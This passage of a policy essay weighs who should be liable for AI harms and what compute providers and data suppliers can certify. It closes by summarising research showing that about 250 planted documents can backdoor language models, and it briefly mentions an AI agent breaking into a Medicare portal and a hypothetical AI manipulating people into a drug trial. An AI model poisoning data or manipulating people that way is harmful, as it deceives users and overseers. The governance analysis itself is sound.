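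In this example, the compute provider would spend $1 million to prevent $0.2 million of harm from a single deployment. With 50 deployments, and with the others already acting, it would prevent $1 million of harm and break even, assuming that one examination covered all 50. If it could achieve the same reduction in harm per deployment for $0.1 million, it would break even at five deployments. So the argument from ability can support a duty on compute providers only if their checks are cheap or protect a great many people.

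The result also depends on the precautions working independently. If the developer's measures prevented only accidents that the deployers would have prevented anyway, joint action with 50 deployments would cost $45.3 million, slightly more than leaving everything to the deployers. The companies would need to share information about failures to find out whether their precautions overlap in this way.

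The cheapest-cost-avoider rule runs into serious difficulty when the parties don't know each other's costs. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision between barges. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can tell which of them a court will later identify as the cheaper avoider. Care by either party also protects the other from liability, so each has a reason to rely on the other, and both take too little care. The paper calls this a "tragedy of common safety". Unlike the barge operators, AI companies can often agree by contract on who will do what, but this does not help when a start-up has published its model's weights and has never heard of the firm using them.

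Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that fines for breaking a rule of conduct can solve the problem, because each party pays for its own breach even if no accident follows. They acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator, free from industry influence. Still, their result gives some support to duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as those a certification rule would create.

### Liability or rules in advance

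Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that affect whether society should control a risk by making people pay for harm or by regulating their conduct beforehand. The factors are differences in knowledge between companies and the authorities, companies' ability to pay, their chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative costs.

In AI, differences in knowledge mostly favour liability. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a company that will have to pay for harm can choose its own precautions. Liability has less of an advantage if the developer does not understand the risk either.

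One reason to favour regulation is that a company that causes harm may escape a lawsuit. The Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model the criminal used.

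It is less clear whether liability or regulation has lower administrative costs. Liability costs little to administer until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to examine safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But there are only a few frontier developers, and examining them would be much cheaper than examining every hospital and software firm that uses their models.

That leaves the ability to pay, which matters most for catastrophic harms and strongly favours regulating them. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may not have to pay in full. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about frontier AI. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but see liability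 as a useful stopgap until regulation exists and a supplement to it afterwards.

Certification could combine some advantages of each, because the company would provide the knowledge that the regulator lacks and the regulator could act on it before an accident.

### Who should have to prove safety

Ability is also a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. An outsider who had to prove that a model was dangerous would need to reconstruct much of the evidence the developer already holds, probably without the developer's help. Developers also expect to profit from their models, and it seems unfair to let them sell a product until someone with less knowledge and less money proves it is unsafe. Bridge builders and toy makers already have to meet safety requirements.

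Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took this position in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024. They argued that frontier developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as companies in aviation and other safety-critical industries do.

Critics can point out that many product rules followed decades of experience and visible harm. Demanding proof that a new technology is safe might keep useful products off the market because nobody knows what would count as proof. Developers can identify hazards before a disaster happens, as engineers routinely do before they build anything, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough, and the burden could be light or impossible to meet depending on that standard.

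British law offers a possible standard. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure people's safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, if prosecutors show that an employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this burden of proof was compatible with the right to a fair trial, partly because employers choose to run regulated businesses and should know what precautions they took.

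A developer under a similar rule would have to show that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, but not that its model was harmless. Section 40 applies only in court, after something has gone wrong, but an employer that expects to need the evidence has a reason to collect it beforehand. A certification rule would go further and require the evidence before release.

Developers' profits are a weaker reason to make them responsible for certification than their knowledge of the model. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn little from them, while thousands of other people benefit. This may be a reason for a less demanding standard, but the company would still have the best evidence about the model's safety.

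### Liability rules that follow ability

Courts can give companies a reason to use all their knowledge and skill to prevent harm, without telling them how to behave, by leading them to expect to pay for any harm they cause. Legal scholars disagree mainly about whether a company should pay only when it has been careless.

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI developers should be strictly liable, meaning liable for harm they cause however careful they were. American courts already apply this rule to people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. Under the ordinary negligence rule, a court deciding whether a driver is liable for hitting a pedestrian considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In Weil's view, a court would similarly check whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but probably not whether it should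 have released a model it did not understand. Because AI safety is an unsolved problem, the standard tests may not be good enough. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had run those tests, so it would have a reason to wait for better ones.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence. A developer receives only part of the benefit of its model, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software may help some attackers but help defenders more. Under negligence, courts can take such benefits into account. Courts can also apply negligence where nobody has sold a product, as when a developer lets someone steal its weights or runs a dangerous agent internally.

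Weil answers that if the benefits of faster development exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm. This argument works for benefits that customers pay for. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on how much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, which probably differs between a subscription chatbot and an open-weight model.

In a negligence claim, the injured person normally has to prove that the developer was careless, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule for clear cases. Under this rule, if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer negligence from that behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, much as an employer must under section 40.

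Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks, because their findings may become evidence against them. This is a problem for the whole argument from ability, because society relies on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. A duty to run particular tests and report the results would at least stop developers from skipping those tests to avoid bad results.

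Other scholars would vary the rule with the kind of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault, through a scheme similar to workers' compensation. This depends on three conditions:

- The company is the cheapest cost avoider that liability can actually deter.
- Consumers have little incentive to avoid the risk themselves, partly because their health insurers do not charge more for using risky AI products.
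- The remaining risk is insurable.

Under this scheme, the patients in the hospital case would receive compensation without having to show which company was careless. Logue thinks that financial advice fails the last condition, because a market crash affects everyone at once. But if one widely used model failed in thousands of hospitals on the same day, the physical risk would start to resemble the financial one.

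Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit all AI. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the harm. They think courts can often judge whether a company's conduct or a product's design was reasonable without knowing how the model reached its decision. A mixed approach suits the way ability varies from one use to another. But the developer of a general-purpose model might face several rules at once and find it hard to predict which would apply.

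The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, explicitly bases responsibility on ability. Its findings describe frontier developers as "best positioned to prevent harm" because they have almost exclusive access to a model's design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If a court found the model defective, an injured person could recover full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. The companies would then divide the cost, partly according to what information each had about the risks. Developers could not shift their share to customers by contract.

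The bill also puts some of the burden of proof on developers. A developer that blamed another company's changes to its model would have to prove that those changes were substantial and had caused the harm, and routine fine-tuning would not count. Developers would have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could draw unfavourable conclusions from any that were missing. Courts would also consider whether the developer had tested the model properly. These provisions partly answer Ramakrishnan's warning, because developers could no longer protect themselves by not knowing about risks they should have tested for. But they would still have little incentive to look for dangers that nobody else had thought of.

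The bill would not extend this liability to a company that only sold training data or rented out machines for training, though a cloud company that hosted a model for others would count as a distributor. So the institute applies the argument from ability mainly to those who make, distribute and use models. Complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim, which suggests that a safety certificate would help a developer in court but not make it immune.

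### Harms larger than a company can pay for

Liability gives a company no reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who would treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such a person may take too little care. They also have less reason to buy full insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would not otherwise have to pay.

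Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. If the developer has $800 billion, under strict liability it expects to lose $8 billion either way, although the expected harm is $10 billion for one release and $50 billion for the other. It therefore has a financial reason to choose the more dangerous one.

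Negligence can work better than strict liability when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. Under negligence, a developer that takes enough care may not have to pay at all, so choosing the safer release could save it everything it owns. Shavell's model supports this, except for companies with very few assets, which will be careless under either rule.

Insurance would make more money available to victims, but Shavell found that it can make companies less careful if insurers cannot observe their precautions. An insurer would therefore want much the same evidence as someone certifying the model, including an estimate of the worst harm the model is likely to cause.

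Weil proposes to deal with the problem by making companies pay punitive damages for near misses, on top of compensation. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The responsible company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a deceptive system might have caused a catastrophe. If there are 1,000 such incidents for every catastrophe, courts can in effect charge companies for a harm 1,000 times larger than the most they could pay at once. With only ten incidents per catastrophe, courts can charge for a harm only ten times larger.

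This requires courts to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, and Weil accepts that the methods for doing so still need work. It also requires warnings to be fairly common. If they are rare, Weil thinks governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. A penalty for false certification could also help, since a regulator could impose it before any disaster and set it at an amount the company could pay.

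## What compute providers can vouch for

Penalizing someone for signing a false certificate is fair only if they could have found out that it was false. Whether a compute provider could find out depends on how much it can see of its customers' work. A cloud company knows a lot about the size of a customer's job but very little about what the job contains.

### Why regulators are interested in compute

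*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for regulating AI through compute. Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to provide it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count the chips and the operations (single additions or multiplications) they perform. Finally, a small number of companies make the chips and run the data centres, so a regulator has few companies to deal with. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip manufacturing will probably not stay this concentrated for long.

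*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering. Airlines already do similar work when they keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. The proposal gives compute providers four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft. It guards the building, updates the hardware and runs the firewalls, while the customer looks after its own accounts and staff. Heim and colleagues think that if both are careful, the models are safe from most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not from government-backed hackers.

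Compute providers already record who rented which machines and for how long, so that they can bill customers. After an accident, investigators could use these records to work out who had trained a model.

Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to check what customers tell it. If a developer says it is training several small models, the provider can check whether the machines' activity looks like the training of a single large model instead. It can also confirm that the customer is the company it claims to be.

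Finally, as an enforcer, the provider can slow down a customer's work, stop it or close the account. Acting against a whole account is easy, but blocking one particular model is much harder because the provider usually can't see which model a customer is running. Heim and colleagues keep this role separate from verification. A regulator might order a provider to cut off a customer because of something the police discovered, and a provider that finds a violation might only report it.

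### What a provider can and cannot see

The provider's view of a customer's work is uneven:

| Property | Can the provider establish it? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Usually, with a thorough check | False documents or a front company |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes, from billing records | The customer may use several providers |
| Type of work, such as training a model or running one | Probably, for large jobs, from power use and network traffic | The customer may disguise the job, at some cost in efficiency |
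| Total computation | Approximately | Billing records give only an upper limit |
| Training data | Not without access to the customer's data | The provider has to take the customer's word |
| Whether the customer ran a safety evaluation | Not without access to its code and data | The provider has to take the customer's word |

Cloud companies deliberately stay out of their customers' code and data, and few developers would rent from one that didn't. The last two rows follow from this business model, so a provider could not easily change them by trying harder.

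The third row is less certain than it may look. In the research that Heim and colleagues review, software that classified jobs on a university computing system was about 95% accurate across ten kinds of AI model. But the researchers had mostly created the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even when nobody is, errors could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs it has to report, and the software misclassifies 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six flagged jobs would be false alarms. The provider would need to ask customers about flagged jobs before reporting them to a regulator.

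### The footprint of a large training run

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Suppose a provider hosts a run of that size on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, which many developers were using at the time.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
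- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would owe nearly $140 million. The chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts. No provider could overlook a customer this large, and there are very few of them.

The exact amount of computation is harder to determine, because chips spend some time waiting for data. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days, which implies only about 2.1 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. At that speed, a customer who rented 29,000 chips for 100 days would get just over halfway to the threshold. If the chips somehow ran at full speed throughout, the customer would reach two and a half times the threshold. The provider can narrow this range by measuring power use or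 reading the chips' performance counters.

The footprint shows that a particular company is probably training a very capable model, and roughly when the training will finish. A regulator can then ask about the company's plans while there is still time to change them.

But a provider can learn almost nothing from the footprint about whether the model will be safe. Suppose two developers each rent 29,000 chips for 100 days. One has removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data and plans three months of tests, and the other has done neither. Their bills, power use and network traffic could be identical. The tests would not stand out later either, because they take much less computing than training and look a lot like ordinary use of the model.

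### What a provider could sign

A provider has enough information to honestly sign a statement like this one, which could be true even if the customer's model were very dangerous: "We verified this customer's identity and owners. Between March and June it used 29,000 of our chips, in a pattern consistent with training one large model. It performed no more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and our buildings and networks met the agreed security standard."

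A provider could do more by checking certificates that others issue. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could refuse to start a large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government, or refuse to host a model that lacks a required licence. The provider would then vouch that it had seen a valid document, but not that the model was safe.

New hardware may eventually let compute providers confirm more about what their customers run. Many recent chips have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can prove certain facts about a job without exposing the rest of it. A developer could use one to show that it ran a named test on a particular model and got a particular score. Heim and colleagues say these techniques have not yet been fully validated in real data centres. Two years later, Ansari still counts cryptographic proof of how a company trained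 a model among the least mature ways of checking AI hardware. If the techniques do work, the provider will be able to confirm that the test took place, but somebody else will have to decide whether it was a good test.

### Compute providers as gatekeepers

Lawyers call a company in this position a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by refusing to sign false accounts. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions under which the law can usefully require gatekeepers to do this. First, there must be serious misconduct that ordinary penalties cannot deter. Second, the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to stop it. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other suppliers are available.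 Fourth, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Catastrophic harm from AI probably meets the condition about penalties, since a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. For smaller harms, such as the injuries in the hospital case, ordinary liability may be enough.

Compute providers already have strong commercial reasons to keep customers' models secure, because customers would leave after a theft. But they have much less reason to turn away a customer who is about to pay them $140 million, especially if they also own part of the customer's business.

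Whether the condition about alternatives holds depends on the size of the job. A customer who needs 50 chips can use almost any provider. But few companies can supply 29,000 connected chips, so a customer refused by several of them might have no option except to build its own data centre or find a provider abroad.

The condition about detection is the hardest to meet, and whether providers meet it depends on what counts as misconduct. If the misconduct is training an unsafe model, they don't, because they cannot detect it at any reasonable cost without reading their customers' code and data. They can often detect fairly cheaply that a customer is training a very large model without telling the government, or renting chips under a false name. So Kraakman's theory supports using providers to enforce someone else's decision about safety, but gives little support to asking them to make that decision.

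### Know-your-customer checks

The best-developed proposal for compute providers, a know-your-customer check, fits this more limited job. It requires a supplier to establish who its customers are and, in some versions, what they use the service for. Banks have done this for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government require these checks of companies that supply computing for frontier AI.

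Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they already bill for. It would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Providers would have to identify customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The US Department of Commerce would build the expertise to run the scheme and try to persuade other countries to adopt a similar one.

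Egan and Heim see this as more precise than export controls on chips. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't get it back or control what the buyer does with it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. When Egan and Heim wrote, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals, partly because it would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, whose machines the US government cannot observe.

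A customer might split a training run between providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Heim and colleagues reply that each generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, training the next generation below it would take more than ten providers, each with an enormous cluster. This argument is strong for a run of 10^27 operations but weaker for a run of 1.5 × 10^26, which two providers could share. To detect such a split, providers would have to exchange information about their customers, which may raise problems under competition law.

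The United States came fairly close to adopting a version of the scheme. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the rule would have required companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify the account's ultimate owner. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model, along with the expected amount of computing, the dates and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The government could have ordered them to close the accounts of malicious hackers, or of customers in countries with a history of supporting such hackers.

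The rule was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, close the gap in the export controls, and monitor the risks of advanced AI. It suited the first two purposes better than the third. It applied only to foreign customers, so a cloud company would not have had to report an American developer. Allison and Triolo also point out that providers would probably have had to ask customers about their safety tests and past security breaches. On those subjects, providers would only have passed on what customers told them.

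Critics worried about the cost to cloud companies and the reaction abroad. A group of French AI experts warned their president that American reporting rules could threaten trade secrets and reinforce American dominance. Some also doubted the legal basis, because the government was relying on a law that gives the president emergency powers over foreign transactions.

The Commerce Department hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but did not. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The requirement to identify foreign customers rested on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, after the SolarWinds hack of government networks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters.

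In April 2026, Ansari rated know-your-customer checks for compute as possible in the near term, straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate between several. The gap in the export controls still seemed to be open that December. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the three main federal AI bills then under discussion concentrate on evaluating models.

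### Companies with their own data centres

All these checks assume that the provider and the developer are different companies. But Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider in this position has an unusually strong incentive to help the developer hide something, because both profit if the model arrives sooner. An independent provider may have a different conflict of interest if it has to judge a customer that competes with it.

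They propose applying the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, and adding inspections, whistleblower protection and perhaps a licence for operating a large data centre. This would preserve the records, but a company reporting on its own data centre is certifying itself. A regulator would have to inspect the meters itself or send someone independent. Some of the most capable models come from companies that supply their own computing, so know-your-customer checks would be least useful for many of the developers that matter most.

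### Privacy and relocation

The objection that customers did not agree to surveillance is fairly weak for large training runs. The provider already has the billing data, the customers are a few big companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could keep most records to themselves and contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

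Foreign customers are harder to reassure. Heim and colleagues note that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. A French developer might reasonably wonder what else would happen to its records. The cloud company could instead report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the US government.

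Strict rules might also drive customers abroad. If only one country required checks, the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to use providers elsewhere. Heim and colleagues compare the problem to tax competition and suggest making a country's access to advanced chips depend on whether it adopts the checks. The United States and its allies can do this only while they control the manufacture of the best chips, and restricting access might harm their own chip companies.

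### Capable models that need little computing

Checks based on the amount of computing will miss dangers that don't require much of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to detect all clusters of this size worldwide.

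These figures are for research, and training the finished models took far more computing. But such research helps later developers reach the same capability more cheaply. A company can also fine-tune an existing model or compress it to run on a home computer. In the hospital case, the software firm's fine-tuning would have used far too little computing for any cloud company to notice.

Defenders of the checks can reply that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest models, so monitoring those models gives governments some warning. This seems reasonable, but regulators would have to keep reviewing the threshold. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, the largest training runs would have grown 64-fold in the three years after Biden's order. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, they will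 end up examining many ordinary models, but if they keep raising it, they will ignore models that were at the frontier a few years earlier and may still be just as dangerous.

### Gains made when a model runs

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or connecting it to tools and letting it work as an agent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would need 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that does more work on each answer. By the arithmetic above, 10^24 operations would take 290 chips for 100 days, which would give a provider little reason to examine the customer more closely.

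The compute provider is still involved at this stage because somebody has to supply the computing that runs the model. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount of computing also indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast, which may matter if the model can cause harm. Identity checks and billing records could therefore be useful too. But Ansari notes that the provider would handle huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs, and that monitoring individual requests intrudes much more on people's privacy. Open-weight models can also run on computers that no cloud company controls.

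These checks would miss an incident like the Medicare breach. A compute provider could have measured how much electricity OpenAI's agent used that day without seeing any sign that the agent had broken into a government portal.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

A company that sells chips outright knows even less than one that rents them out. In late 2026, Congress began examining how much Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, knew or should have known about one of its customers, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. US officials suspected that some of the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia had ended up in China in breach of export controls.

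Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month and says it did so voluntarily. Megaspeed was not on the government's list of restricted companies, and Nvidia had not received the formal letter the department uses to tell a seller it needs a licence for a particular customer.

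On 1 December 2026, members of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for 11 hours. Huang said in a prepared statement that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that to the best of his knowledge one customer, Megaspeed, had not diverted any. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang later acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had checked the company or why it had stopped selling to it. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman called this "willful blindness".

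The phrase matters because, under American export rules, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer this awareness if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. Huang's answers do not settle whether Nvidia did that. The head of a very large company may not remember checks that its staff made, so the company's files would be better evidence.

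PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that on 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors still have to prove the charge. If they are right, checking Megaspeed's name and address would have achieved very little, because Megaspeed was a real company. Nvidia would have needed to know who controlled it, who its customers were and where the servers were after delivery. Banks already make such deeper checks on high-risk customers, and sometimes commission intelligence reports on their owners. Nvidia could have made some of these checks a condition of sale.

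Megaspeed was also a compute provider, so a know-your-customer scheme would have made it one of the companies responsible for checking who was using the chips. A dishonest provider can sign whatever certificate the law requires, so a regulator that relies on providers also has to check them.

The government may have known more than Nvidia did. Gioino notes that Huang's defence becomes easier if officials suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally told Nvidia, and members of both parties have asked what the Commerce Department told the company. A seller can reasonably be expected to investigate a customer's owners, but it lacks a government's intelligence sources. If governments want companies to certify their customers, they will have to tell those companies which customers worry them before the chips ship. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but that did not affect the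 chips it had already delivered.

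## What suppliers of training data can vouch for

Unlike cloud companies, organisations that supply training data can often read it, but they rarely know which models it will go into or what the developer will mix it with. Certifying a dataset's origin and contents requires describing existing data, whereas certifying the behaviour of a model trained on it requires predicting that behaviour, usually before anyone has built the model.

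### Who controls training data

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides control of data among four roles. Creators write, record or label the material. Hosts store it and make it available. Aggregators decide what belongs in a collection, sometimes without storing any of it. Users choose collections and train models on them.

One organisation may have several of these roles. A newspaper creates articles, hosts them and usually owns the rights, so it can refuse to license them. A social media site mostly hosts what other people created. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, collects and stores copies of public pages. Labelling firms count as creators, because a label is new information about a record. Developers also supply some of their own data by scraping the web, keeping their users' conversations and generating text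 with their own models.

Many creators and hosts could not certify anything, because they do not know that their material is in a dataset. Aggregators know more, but if their dataset is a list of links, their description of the material may be wrong by the time a developer downloads it. Pages disappear, and somebody can take over an expired web address and put something else there. One remedy is to publish a hash of each file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file does.

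### The LAION-5B dataset

The non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with accompanying text. LAION took the links from Common Crawl and says it applied its own filters for illegal content before release. Stability AI helped fund the dataset, and parts of it were used to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel, then at Stanford, compared hashes of the images with child-protection organisations' databases, and found more candidates with classifiers and searches for similar images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the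 abuse material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. The final count was 1,008 working links, or about one in every 5.8 million.

Several organisations could have checked earlier. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed whether their datasets might contain such images. LAION had also computed hashes of the images in early 2023, to stop anyone from swapping them for others, but it needed lists of known abuse images to compare them with. LAION's (2024) account of the clean-up reports 1,129 matches with the Canadian centre's list and only 18 with that of its existing partner, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. If LAION had used only its partner's list, it could have announced a successful check while missing nearly all the images that the Canadian list identified.

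The developers that downloaded the images could have run the same comparison themselves. Stability AI had paid for part of the work, so the non-profit that gave the dataset away arguably should not have borne the whole duty.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a new version in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion links. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing its hashes with 16.2 million from the child-protection organisations and more from Thiel. More than half of these were probably dead already. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for data on this scale. It claims only that the new version contains no links to suspected abuse images that its partners knew of by July 2024. Anyone with access to the same lists could test this claim, but it does not cover images that nobody had yet identified.

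The new version did not change the models that developers had already trained. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the AI company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but the removal could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

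For some dangers, cleaning the training data makes the model safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing texts about hazardous biology before training would keep a model from learning about it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

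The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and scored close to chance on one of the two main tests of hazardous knowledge. They also resisted attempts to teach them what had been filtered out, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models.

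But a filtered model could still use hazardous information if a user or a search tool put it in the prompt. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried worked against further training combined with such information in the prompt. The models were also small by current standards, and the tests used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering seems to work less well on a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text and found their models sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien's team suspects that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to be rude or compliant without precise knowledge. If so, a supplier can usefully remove hazardous biology but should not expect to remove deceptiveness in the same way.

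Even a model's knowledge depends on its whole training set. A developer might mix carefully filtered text from one supplier with unfiltered text from another. The first supplier could truthfully certify its filter, but the model could still learn what the filter was meant to keep out.

### A small number of planted documents

Someone may also put harmful material into training data on purpose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to give models of every size a hidden but low-stakes fault, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Earlier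 researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

Anthropic says the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. It also says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers found complex behaviours harder to plant. So the experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model dangerous.

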